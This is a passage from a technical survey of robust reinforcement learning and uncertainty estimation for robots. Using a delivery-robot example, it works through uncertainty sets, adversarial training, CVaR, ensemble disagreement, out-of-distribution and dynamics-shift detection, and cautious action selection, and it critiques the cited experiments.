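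Conditions in different parts of a real building are usually related, but a rectangular adversary sets them independently in each state. If a polished floor is slippery at the top of the stairs, it is probably slippery in the corridor too, and the robot could notice this before it reached the stairs. The adversary can make the floor slippery at the top of each staircase and nowhere else, so training prepares the policy for buildings that are unlikely to exist.

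### How the size of the set changes the choice

Suppose a safe action is worth 5, while a risky one is worth 10 with a nominal probability of 0.8 and otherwise 0. The risky action is worth 8 on average, so an ordinary policy takes it. If an adversary may lower the probability of success by d, the risky action is worth only

10 × (0.8 − d).

With d = 0.4, the risky action is worth 4, and the robust policy chooses the safe action. The two actions tie at d = 0.3, so allowing a drop of 0.2 produces the same behaviour as training without robustness, while allowing 0.4 loses 3 points per decision if the nominal model is correct.

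The radius means something different for each type of set. In the table, p is the nominal probability of an outcome and p′ is the adversary's.

| Distance | Definition | Radius at which the actions tie |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation (TV) | ½ Σ \|p′ − p\|, the amount of probability moved | 0.30 |
| Chi-squared | Σ (p′ − p)² / p | 0.56 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | Σ p′ log(p′/p), with natural logarithms | 0.22 |
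| Wasserstein | The least total of probability moved × distance moved | 0.30 × the distance between the two outcomes |

A radius of 0.4 therefore leads to the safe action with a TV or KL set but not with a chi-squared set, where the risky action is still worth about 5.5.

The sets also differ in which outcomes the adversary can add. With a chi-squared or KL set, the adversary can change only the probabilities of outcomes that the nominal model treats as possible. If the simulator gives the robot no chance of skidding off the top stair, the adversary can't add that outcome. With a total variation (TV) set it can, but moving probability to a leap across the building counts as no larger a change than moving the same probability to a short skid. With a Wasserstein set, the leap counts as a larger change, which usually matches physical errors better.

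The effect of a small radius accumulates over a long task. Suppose a delivery takes 100 steps and the robot earns +1 for delivering, −1 for falling and 0 for declining the job. A TV radius of 0.01 lets the adversary add a 1% chance of falling at every step, even on a flat floor. The robot then completes only 37% of deliveries (0.99¹⁰⁰), for an average return of about −0.27. With any radius above about 0.007, the robust policy declines every delivery.

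### Adversarial training and conditional value at risk

Nobody can list every state of a real building, so developers often approximate the robust problem. In adversarial training, a second policy applies disturbances, such as pushes to the robot's body, and receives the negative of the robot's reward. The two policies train together or in turns, and a limit on the force of the pushes serves as the radius. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) note that a robust MDP is equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game of this kind, in which one player chooses actions and the other chooses transition probabilities.

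Cha and colleagues' random torques push the robot regardless of where it is. A trained adversary can learn to push only at the top of the stairs, and the robot can learn to stay away from them. How well this training works depends on how good the adversary is. If it never discovers that a sideways push near the stairs causes a fall, the robot gets no practice at resisting one. If it is too strong, the robot may never complete a delivery and so have no successes to learn from.

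Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst share α of cases, is a compromise between the average and the worst case. The worst 40% of attempts at the risky action consist of the 20% that earn 0 and another 20% that earn 10, so the CVaR at α = 0.4 is 5, the same as the safe action. At α = 1/3 it is 4. The adversary who lowers the probability of success by 0.3 or 0.4 produces the same two values, because CVaR is itself a worst case over a set of probability distributions, those the adversary can reach by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α.

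The "cases" can be episodes in one environment, where CVaR protects against bad luck in a known building, or different environments, where it protects against not knowing which building the robot will face. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic and points to methods that average over a quantile of the uncertainty set instead. The k-of-N policies in the section on acting cautiously use a similar idea. A developer with 200 simulated buildings could update the policy only on the 20 where it currently does worst, but if several of those 20 have bricked-up entrances, much of the training is wasted.

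### What robustness costs in samples

Robust training can need either more or less data than ordinary training, depending on the set. Chen and colleagues consider a simulator that can produce a sample from any state and action. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an ordinary MDP needs about

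SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples. With a TV set, the robust problem needs about

SA / ((1 − γ)² max(1 − γ, σ) ε²).

For a discount factor of 0.99 and a radius of 0.3, that is one-thirtieth as many. With a chi-squared set of the same radius, the corresponding lower bound is about 31 times the number for the ordinary MDP.

TV uncertainty sets can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate state values, because the adversary pulls every state's value towards that of the worst state, so the values vary less. A chi-squared set magnifies errors in the nominal model. With a radius of 1, the adversary can raise the probability of a 1-in-10,000 outcome to about 1 in 100. If the outcome never appears in the data, its estimated probability is zero and the adversary can't raise it. The policy may therefore depend heavily on whether the sample happened to include a rare outcome such as a fall. For KL sets,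 *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) derives tighter upper and lower bounds than earlier work.

### Learning robustly from ordinary episodes

A real robot can't start from an arbitrary state. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) learn a robust policy from ordinary episodes in the nominal environment. One set of networks estimates Q, and another network learns the quantity needed to calculate the worst case, so the method doesn't need a separate minimization for every state and action. They prove that the total shortfall in worst-case return grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks.

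The proof assumes that the worst-case models never lead to states that are impossible in the nominal environment. Without this assumption, the agent could need exponentially many samples, because it would have to prepare for situations it never encounters during training. For example, a robot that trains only on the ground floor can't learn from experience what happens at the top of a staircase.

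Their experiments use CartPole, a simulated cart that moves left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps. They trained agents for 500 episodes under normal conditions, with three random seeds, and then changed the physics:

- With poles from a quarter to twice the normal length, the robust agent scored close to the maximum of 500, while the best non-robust method scored between about 330 and 480.
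- With the cart's force reduced by 40% to 80%, the robust agent scored about 150 to 400, and DQN scored below about 260. At reductions of 40% to 50%, the robust agent's lead over the stronger non-robust methods was typically only 5% to 15%.

Part of this advantage may come from tuning, since the robust agent's settings were chosen separately for each kind of change. A developer who doesn't know what will change can't do that.

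It is also unclear why the robust agent did better. CartPole's physics are deterministic. If the worst outcome is a fallen pole, after which the agent earns no more reward, then a TV adversary with radius σ multiplies the value of every next state by 1 − σ. An exact solution would therefore be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning with a smaller discount factor, such as 0.495 instead of 0.99 for a radius of 0.5. The calculation does not involve pole length or force. The practical algorithm only approximates the exact solution, so the gains may come partly from other differences in how it learns.

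### Robust planning on Frozen Lake

In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) add an adversary to Monte Carlo tree search. Tree search plans by simulating many futures from the current state and concentrating on the promising ones. The robust version values each action by its worst case within a set around the simulated outcomes. They tested it on Frozen Lake, a 4×4 grid with holes in the ice, where a slip replaces the chosen move with a random one. The probability of slipping in the planner's model may differ from the real one. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for the standard planner and the robust planner with a Wasserstein set.

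| Slip assumed in planning | Planner | Actual slip 0.1 | Actual slip 0.3 | Actual slip 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Standard | 100 | 71 | 34 |
| 0 | Robust | 100 | 72 | 45 |
| 0.1 | Standard | 65 | 41 | 21 |
| 0.1 | Robust | 97 | 68 | 38 |
| 0.3 | Standard | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.3 | Robust | 58 | 32 | 20 |

When both planners assumed some slipping, the robust one did far better, even when the assumed probability was exactly right (97% against 65% at 0.1). Most of its advantage therefore can't come from coping with a wrong model. Both planners did best when they assumed no slipping at all, even on a lake where half of all moves slipped, which resembles the indoor-training effect. Each planner had 4,000 simulated futures, and a model that includes slipping probably spreads them over too many possibilities for the search to find a good route.

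Among the planners that assumed no slipping, the robust one led clearly only when the actual slip probability was 0.5, where it scored 45% against 34%. Chance could explain that gap if each figure comes from 100 attempts, as the use of 100 random seeds suggests. The chi-squared version should perform like the standard planner here, because its adversary has nothing to change when the model contains no slipping. Yet it scored 62% against the standard planner's 71% when the actual slip probability was 0.3, which gives an idea of how large chance differences can be.

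Dam and colleagues also varied the radius in a betting game, in which a player with 5 units tries to reach 10. The planner assumed a 60% chance of winning each bet. A small radius worked better when the real chance was 60% or higher, and a large radius gave better success rates when it was lower.

The robust choice in this game isn't necessarily the timid one. At the assumed odds, betting one unit at a time succeeds 88% of the time and staking all 5 units at once succeeds 60% of the time. If an adversary can lower the chance of winning to 40%, those figures become 12% and 40%, so the single large bet has the better worst case. (Dam and colleagues describe their robust planners as making smaller bets, which doesn't fit this arithmetic.)

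### When the real environment is outside the set

The worst-case guarantee covers only environments in the set. In the example with a safe and a risky action, a policy trained with a TV radius of 0.2 chooses the risky action because that action's worst case in the set is worth 6. If the real probability of success is 0.3, the risky action is worth only 3. A larger radius would have prevented this mistake, but it doesn't protect against changes outside the set. If a flood makes the safe action worth nothing, the policy trained with a radius of 0.4 earns 0, while the ordinary policy still earns 8. Ghosh, Atia and Wang likewise found that, at a fixed training radius, returns eventually fell as the test conditions moved further from normal.

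Appel and Kosoy point out that most work on robust reinforcement learning assumes a set centred on a known model and training data from that model, which requires an accurate enough simulator. They instead have the agent learn in the real environment, using hypotheses that describe it only partly. A hypothesis might give exact probabilities for how the robot's wheels respond but only a range of behaviour for the people in the corridor. The agent has to learn which hypothesis is true while the people do anything the true hypothesis allows. Regret here is the gap between the agent's return and the best return it could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis.

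For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that this regret grows as √T over T episodes, but their algorithm isn't computationally efficient. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a special case with no changing state, in which linear equations constrain the average outcome of each action. It also shows that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard, which almost certainly rules out an efficient algorithm for them. With this approach, the agent doesn't need a complete model, but one of its hypotheses must still be true.

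### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy and Appel helped develop, separates uncertainty that an agent can express as probabilities from Knightian uncertainty, which it can't. An infra-Bayesian agent averages over the first kind and assumes the worst about the second. Its update rule keeps track of the value of outcomes that observations have ruled out, so a plan that was best before the observations remains best afterwards.

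Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In their main test, the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. One gives 1 point with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7, but the agent isn't told which is which. In "risky" worlds, the lever that gives points more often also has a small chance of taking away 1,000 points. The Bayesian agents start with a prior probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent leaves that probability unspecified. The table shows results for the agents that always chose the lever they currently valued most.

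| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian agent with the right prior and avoided most of the catastrophes that a Bayesian agent with the wrong prior suffered. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to a regret of 39.6. The levers differ by 0.4 points per pull, so it chose the worse lever 99 times, almost the whole run.

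A much less pessimistic prior would also have avoided the trap. The regret figures imply that each pull of the trapped lever has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, for an average loss of 10 points. The lever's extra reward is only 0.4 points per pull, so a Bayesian agent that has worked out which lever gives more reward should avoid the trapped one if the probability of a risky world is above about 4% (0.4/10 = 0.04). The comparison uses a prior of 1%, below that threshold. The agents' hypotheses include both safe and risky worlds, so the experiment tests a wrong prior rather than an unforeseen danger.

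### States the agent didn't know existed

In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that reaches a state missing from its list of possible states. The agent adds the state to its list, starts it at the average value of the states it already knows, and then learns its value from experience in the usual way. They prove that total regret still grows only as the square root of the number of episodes, about as slowly as for good algorithms that know every state from the start. The paper's main text reports no experiments.

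The proof relies on two strong assumptions. New states must rarely be better than the average known state, which ensures that the starting estimate isn't too low. Every action in every state must also have some minimum chance of leading directly to every other state. For 10,000 episodes of 100 steps, with the guarantee allowed a 5% chance of failing, that minimum is about 0.04%. The agent then can never get stuck, and with high probability it discovers all the states within about 100 episodes.

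The second assumption doesn't hold for a delivery robot, even when read loosely, because the robot can't move from the bottom of a stairwell to the front desk in one step, and a bad enough fall would permanently disable it. The starting value is also poorly suited to avoiding catastrophes, because it would treat the edge of the first staircase a robot ever meets as an average place to be until the robot had tried it.

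Earlier work addresses closely related problems, although Zhu and colleagues describe this one as untouched in reinforcement learning. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) studies agents that don't know all the actions available to them and must decide whether to keep looking for more. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) lets an agent discover new variables that describe its situation, and reports convergence to optimal policies in problems with around a million states. For instance, a robot that had never modelled doors could add "door open or closed" to its description of a corridor. This would give it more information than adding a single new state with an average value.

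## Estimating what the policy does not know

Robust training makes a policy cautious even in buildings where what it learned in training works well. A more selective approach is to estimate at each step how poorly training has covered the current situation. Kenton and colleagues did this in CoinRun, using disagreement among five agents to predict deaths. The estimate should rise before the policy fails and stay low the rest of the time. None of the common estimators does this reliably, and each fails in different situations.

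### Separating disagreement from chance

Suppose the reward is 1 for delivering the parcel and 0 for any other outcome, so the value of a route is the probability of delivering the parcel. Five separately trained networks estimate this value for two routes, one using a lift and the other a ramp. In the training buildings, the lift was out of service half the time, and there were no ramps.

| | Take the lift | Take the ramp |
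|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Network 2 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Network 3 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Network 4 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Network 5 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Predicted chance | 0.250 | 0.105 |
| Disagreement | 0.000 | 0.145 |

The averages are identical, but the uncertainty behind them is different. If network k predicts pₖ and the average is p̄, the variance of the outcome splits into two parts:

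p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₖ(1 − pₖ) + average of (pₖ − p̄)².

The average of pₖ(1 − pₖ) measures the randomness that the networks predict, and estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The average of (pₖ − p̄)² measures how much the networks disagree, and estimates epistemic uncertainty. The two add up to 0.25 for both routes, but almost all of the lift's total is predicted randomness, while 58% of the ramp's is disagreement. *JUCAL* (2026) draws the same contrast for classifiers, between networks that all give every class equal probability and networks that each confidently choose a different class. Both groups produce the same average prediction.

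If returns can take any value, each network has to output their spread as well as their mean. A plain DQN outputs only the mean, so an ensemble of DQNs can measure how much the networks disagree, but not how much randomness they predict in the returns.

Disagreement between Q-networks can help detect high value estimates that are wrong. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a language model planned steps for a robot and sometimes proposed an impossible one, such as picking up a table. The Q-networks had never been trained on such steps and gave some of them high values, so the robot selected them. But the variance between the networks' estimates was about ten times higher for impossible steps than for familiar ones, so a simple threshold could separate the two.

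An ensemble multiplies the computation needed for training and for each decision by the number of networks. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used five to ten networks to predict an environment's dynamics and found no appreciable improvement beyond ten.

Monte Carlo dropout saves training time because it needs only one trained network. It keeps dropout on at test time and runs the same state through the network several times, with different units switched off each time. The variance of the predictions serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Each decision still takes several passes, and *ELLIPSE* (2026) describes that delay as prohibitive for real-time robots. The variance also does not necessarily shrink as data accumulate, because dropout keeps switching units off however often the network has seen a state.

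### Distance, density and the policy's own confidence

Other estimators measure how far the current state lies from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance of a state x from the training average μ is

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where the covariance matrix Σ records how much each reading normally varies and how the readings vary together. If the robot's tilt normally has a standard deviation of 1°, a tilt of 3° above average contributes 9, provided that tilt varies independently of the other readings. A density estimator instead checks how many training states lie close by, which works better when familiar states form several separate clusters. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to copy the outputs of another, whose weights are random and fixed. The copy is accurate on training states and usually poor elsewhere, so its error measures novelty.

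These methods add little computation. They can work on raw sensor readings or on the features inside the policy's network, but the network's features may omit the change that matters. For example, if every training building had carpet, representing floor texture did not improve the policy's performance, so the network may produce almost the same features for polished stone as for carpet.

The policy's own output is the cheapest source of all. Its entropy,

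H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. But the robot can pass a pillar equally well on either side, so entropy can be high when nothing is uncertain. It can also be low in very unfamiliar states. Charpentier and colleagues note that PPO policies built from standard ReLU networks provably become overconfident for extreme inputs. Such a network is linear in pieces, so its outputs eventually grow in proportion to the input. If the scores for two actions are 2 and 1, the policy chooses the better one with probability 73%. An input ten times as extreme might produce scores of 20 and 10, and a probability of 99.995%.

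### Four requirements and four estimators

Charpentier and colleagues set out how uncertainty estimates should behave during training and in test environments. During training, epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent gains experience of one environment. An agent that explores by sampling from its epistemic uncertainty should also need fewer steps to learn than one that samples from its aleatoric uncertainty. With an ensemble, epistemic sampling means picking one network at random and taking the action it estimates to have the highest value. Aleatoric sampling means drawing a possible return for each action and taking the action with the highest draw, which favours actions with highly variable returns. In test environments, epistemic sampling should earn more reward than aleatoric sampling, and epistemic uncertainty should be higher in very unfamiliar environments, as noted in the first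 section.

They added four estimators to DQN: dropout, an ensemble, deep kernel learning and PostNet. Deep kernel learning feeds the network's features to a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from a set of reference points. PostNet estimates how densely the training data cover the current features and converts this into an amount of experience, n. It then combines the network's estimate with a deliberately vague prior:

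(n₀ × prior + n × estimate) / (n₀ + n), with n₀ = 1.

With n = 99, the network's estimate has 99% of the weight. Far from the data, n approaches zero and nearly all the weight shifts to the vague prior.

The tests used CartPole, LunarLander (landing a small spacecraft) and Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum), with five random seeds. Only PostNet's epistemic uncertainty fell during training, while the other methods' rose or did not settle. Epistemic sampling performed better than aleatoric sampling for dropout, ensembles and PostNet, both in training and in disturbed test environments. Deep kernel learning doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

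To test detection, Charpentier and colleagues replaced every state with random noise. Deep kernel learning and PostNet detected the noise very well, while dropout and ensembles detected it poorly. In milder tests, deep kernel learning and PostNet became more uncertain as noise in the states increased. Disturbed actions were the hardest to detect.

An earlier comparison, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), changed the physics of some environments and corrupted the images in others. Of the three methods tested, ensembles detected these changes best and most consistently. The difference in tests may explain why the results conflict, since pure noise is unlike anything a building produces and suits estimators whose uncertainty is designed to grow with distance from the training data. A developer should therefore compare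 estimators on changes the robot might encounter.

### A familiar state with an uncertain future

A robot in an ordinary lobby may be about to follow a route that ends at an unfamiliar ramp. RND would report nothing unusual in the lobby, because it measures only whether the current state is new. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, extend the idea to the states that the policy will reach later. Their method, UVU, treats a fixed random network g as if it were a value function and works out the rewards that would make it correct:

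r = g(s, a) − γ g(s′, a′).

A second network u learns from these rewards with ordinary Bellman updates. If the recorded experience covers everything the policy would do, u can recover g. If the policy would take an action missing from the recordings, the rewards no longer determine the values, and u differs from g in earlier states too. The squared difference between u and g is the uncertainty estimate. Zanger and colleagues prove that for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared difference equals the variance of an ensemble of value networks.

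They tested this with agents that had to open a door of a given colour. The agents learned from recordings of a player that played expertly in most situations but consistently failed in some, such as when the door was on the north wall. Before each episode, each agent rejected the tasks it was most uncertain about and attempted one of the rest. The table gives average returns.

| How the agent rejected tasks | Smallest grids | Largest grids |
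|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| RND | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 6.72 |

A single UVU model matched the largest ensemble. Plain RND did worse than random rejection, although a modified version scored 10.41 and 5.64. The ensemble of 35 clearly beat the ensemble of 15 on the largest grids, so ten networks, the limit that was enough for predicting dynamics, may be too few for predicting values.

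Ensembles can also be overconfident in gaps between familiar states. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) tested uncertainty estimators on eight standard prediction datasets, leaving out the middle third of the data along one variable. They measured how well each estimator flagged the points in the gap that the model predicted badly, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An ordinary ensemble scored 0.734.

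A common improvement adds a different fixed random function to each network. Training cancels the function where there are data, and what remains elsewhere indicates uncertainty. The score was only 0.749 when the added functions were the usual random ReLU networks. These functions are almost straight lines over the range of the data, so cancelling one on both sides of a gap also largely cancels it inside the gap. Functions that vary more quickly raised the score to 0.844.

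However, the ordinary ensemble was better at ranking errors by size. The correlation between its uncertainty and its actual error was 0.30, compared with 0.18 for the method that detected unfamiliar points best. A developer who wants to detect unfamiliar points may therefore choose a different estimator from one who wants to compare the risks of different actions.

### When every frame looks normal

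A robot braking on polished stone travels farther after a given command than it did in training, but the positions and speeds it passes through may all have been common in training. A detector that checks one state at a time will miss this change until the skid leads to an unusual state. So will an ensemble of Q-networks, because its only inputs are the current state and action. Similarly, checking camera frames one at a time will miss a half-second lag in the feed, because each frame looks normal.

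Detecting such changes requires comparing what happened with what was expected. A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a large prediction error suggests that the dynamics have changed. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built early benchmarks for changed dynamics and monitored the prediction errors of a network with memory. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* later added disturbances correlated over time and found that the leading detectors failed on them.

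In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on nine faults in LunarLander. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs, then introduced each fault a third of the way through 20 new runs. Their dynamics detector samples many possible next states from an ensemble of networks and uses the smallest squared error among them as its score. An outcome close to a sample from any network therefore raises no alarm, even if it wasn't the most likely one.

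The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each of six of the faults. "False alarms" is the share of normal steps flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of faulty steps. The delay uses each detector's own preset threshold, and a delay of 334 steps means the detector never raised an alarm.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy observations | Statistics over a time window | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
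| Stuck engine command | Density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| All movements magnified | Dynamics model | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Movements gradually magnified | Dynamics model | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Delayed observations | Dynamics model | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Movements magnified for one engine only | Dynamics model | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

Noisy observations were easy to detect, but changed dynamics were much harder. Larger changes were also easier to detect than smaller ones. The dynamics model's AUROC was 0.93 when movements were 2.2 times their normal size, but only 0.61 when they were 15% larger than normal. A slightly slippery floor may be closer to the smaller change.

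The dynamics model was slow to raise the alarm because its threshold was the highest score from any held-out normal step. When all movements were magnified, the time-window detector raised the alarm after 27 steps, with an AUROC of 0.899. The time-window detector would be the better choice for a robot near a staircase.

The score for the single-engine fault is low partly because the benchmark labels every step after the fault begins as faulty, including steps when the engine is off and the dynamics are normal. If that engine ran on 30% of steps, a detector that recognized every altered movement but nothing else would score only 0.65 (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5).

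Mittag and colleagues also found that the usual way of scoring detectors can inflate their scores. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, scored 0.901 when they compared steps after the fault with steps before it. But it also scored 0.812 on runs with no fault, because its output rises late in an episode. When they instead compared steps after the fault with the same time steps in normal runs, as in the table, its score fell to 0.539. All these results come from one policy in one simple environment, so they are better evidence about which kinds of fault are hard to detect than about which detector to use.

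Simple detectors can be competitive. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) use only the mean of an episode's observations and its similarity to a summary of training. They report accuracy about 5 percentage points higher than strong baselines, with about 600 times less computation. Because the detector uses statistics for a whole episode, it suits a daily check of the robot better than an emergency stop.

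Detectors trained on examples of faults may recognize only those faults. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) studies robot policies that take images and language as input, and uses the network's internal representations to estimate how far the task has progressed. If this estimate stops rising, the robot is probably in trouble. The detector based on this estimate learned only from normal runs. Its AUROC was 0.796 on the tasks that the rival detectors had trained on and 0.833 on held-out tasks, where every rival did worse than on its training tasks.

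### Using disagreement to decide how much to randomize

Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, use an ensemble to decide when domain randomization has gone far enough. Their method, UARL, works as follows:

1. Train a policy and several Q-networks on data from a narrow range of simulated environments. Collect further data from a slightly wider range, and penalize the Q-networks for fitting it.
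2. Run an existing safe controller on the real robot and pass the recordings to the Q-networks.
3. If the networks disagree too much about the recordings, add the wider range to the training data, choose a still wider one and continue training. Otherwise, deploy the policy.

The penalty for each network is

exp(−(Q − target)² / 2δ²),

where the target is the other side of the Bellman equation and δ = 0.01. It equals 1 when the network satisfies the equation exactly and about 0.01 when it misses by 0.03. This pushes each network away from its own target, but nothing in the formula makes two networks miss in different directions. That depends on their random starting weights.

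Danesh and colleagues tried UARL on ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. They first trained a policy with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the robot's body. The Q-networks' estimates differed too much on ten recorded runs of the real robot, so the method rejected the policy. The method accepted the policy after training with a range of 3 kg and a similarly widened friction range. The robot then walked without failing on concrete, carpet and polished terrazzo, in 60-second trials that included a 3 kg load. The simulator's default range was 5 kg, so the method also avoided some unnecessary randomization.

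The trials show that the approved policy worked, but they didn't test whether the rejected one would have failed. In a simulated task, the researchers deployed policies whether or not they were approved, and returns rose as disagreement fell over three rounds of training. More training could have caused both trends, so this only modestly supports the threshold. UARL also widens one parameter at a time, and it depends on recordings that represent deployment, so ten runs on dry floors can't show how the policy would handle a wet one.

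### Networks that agree and are wrong

Danesh and colleagues' analysis includes an equation that shows what disagreement leaves out. If the networks' estimates have mean μ and variance σ², and the correct value is Q*, then

average squared error = σ² + (μ − Q*)².

An ensemble measures only σ², the disagreement among its networks. If five networks all give a route a value of 0.9 and its true value is −1, their disagreement is zero and their average squared error is 3.61. This can easily happen when the networks share training data. Suppose every dark rectangle on the floors of the 200 training buildings was a doormat. All five networks may learn that dark rectangles are safe to cross, and so give a high value to a route that leads into an unlit stairwell.

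Disagreement also depends on choices unrelated to the data. Young shows that when networks fit a fixed dataset exactly, their disagreement elsewhere can be noise left over from their starting weights. In the linear case, doubling the scale of those weights quadruples the variance, even with the same data. A threshold chosen for one training setup may therefore be wrong for another.

Larger models can make disagreement within an ensemble a worse measure of uncertainty. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) trained several random forests, each of which averages many decision trees, and found that the forests disagreed less as they gained trees. Each forest averages away more of its own randomness, so the forests become more alike even where they have no data. The paper argues that large neural networks can behave like ensembles internally, so ensembles of them can also disagree less as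 the networks grow.

### Novelty that doesn't matter

The opposite error is to flag something harmless. If the new building has green walls and the training buildings all had white ones, a density detector that works on camera images may flag every frame. Disagreement among the networks' value estimates can help, but only if training included enough colours for the networks to learn that colour doesn't affect the return.

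*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) detects unfamiliar environments by how well the robot performs in them, not by how they look. It trains a policy with a guaranteed bound on its performance in environments from the training distribution. If the robot does worse than the bound allows, that is evidence of a different distribution. The method limits the rates of both false alarms and missed shifts, and it needed only a handful of trials in tests with a grasping robot and a drone. But it can't detect a shift until the robot performs badly, so it is only suitable where failures do little harm, such as dropping an object.

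### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if danger is rare. Suppose that 1 step in 1,000 is dangerous and that a detector catches 90% of dangerous steps while flagging 1% of safe ones. In 100,000 steps, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. The share of alarms that are real is

90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%.

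For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09%. This problem does not show up in benchmarks with equal numbers of normal and faulty steps, where 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real. Mittag and colleagues' test of magnified movements had a 17% false alarm rate. At that rate, only about 1 alarm in 180 would be real if 1 step in 1,000 were faulty.

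At a false alarm rate of 1%, a delivery of 300 steps produces about three false alarms. This may be tolerable if the robot responds by slowing down for a moment, but not if it calls a person each time. (The section on asking for help covers what should follow an alarm.)

One remedy is to wait for two alarms in a row. If the detector's errors were independent from step to step, this would catch 81% of dangers that last two steps and flag 0.01% of safe pairs of steps. If 1 pair in 1,000 were dangerous, about 89% of alarms would be real. In practice the errors are rarely independent, since an unusual carpet that causes one false alarm will probably cause another on the next step. Developers should therefore count false alarms over complete deliveries in realistic conditions instead of multiplying single-step error rates.

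## Making the policy act cautiously when it is uncertain

The simplest way for a policy to use an uncertainty estimate is to subtract a multiple of it from each action's value and take the action with the highest result:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) − β × u(s, a).

Here u is the uncertainty, such as the standard deviation of an ensemble's estimates, and β sets how cautious the policy is. Suppose one action has an estimated value of 10 ± 6 and another 7 ± 1. An agent that ignores uncertainty takes the first. At β = 0.6 both actions score 6.4, and at any larger β the agent takes the second. *UNIQ* (2026) calls such a score a "lower confidence bound", a figure the true value probably exceeds.

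If the estimates are right on average, taking the second action gives up 3 points each time. A developer may accept that loss because the reward understates how bad a disaster would be. Caution also helps because the highest of many uncertain estimates is usually too high. Suppose an agent compares ten unfamiliar actions, each truly worth 5, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 6. The highest estimate will be about 14 on average, so the agent will usually pass up a familiar action worth 7 for one worth 5. With β = 1, the unfamiliar action with the highest estimate still scores about 8, while the familiar one (7 ± 1) scores 6. With β = 2, the scores are about 2 and 5, so the agent usually chooses the familiar action.

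The right β therefore depends on how many actions the agent compares. It also depends on the estimator, because the scale of the starting weights can change how much the networks' predictions differ. No β helps if every action is equally uncertain, because subtracting the same amount from each action's estimated value leaves their order unchanged.

### Adding uncertainty in training, subtracting it in deployment

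During training, the agent can learn from a bad outcome, and an action with an uncertain value may turn out to be the best one. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that many exploration methods therefore add a bonus for uncertainty to an action's estimated value, so that the agent tries the action and collects data about it. A deployed policy that has stopped learning can't use that data, so it should subtract a penalty for uncertainty instead.

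An early study of pedestrian avoidance used both signs in one system. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, trained five networks to predict the probability of a collision for each of 11 possible movements. They ran each network 20 times with dropout, which gave 100 predictions per movement. The simulated vehicle then chose the movement with the lowest cost:

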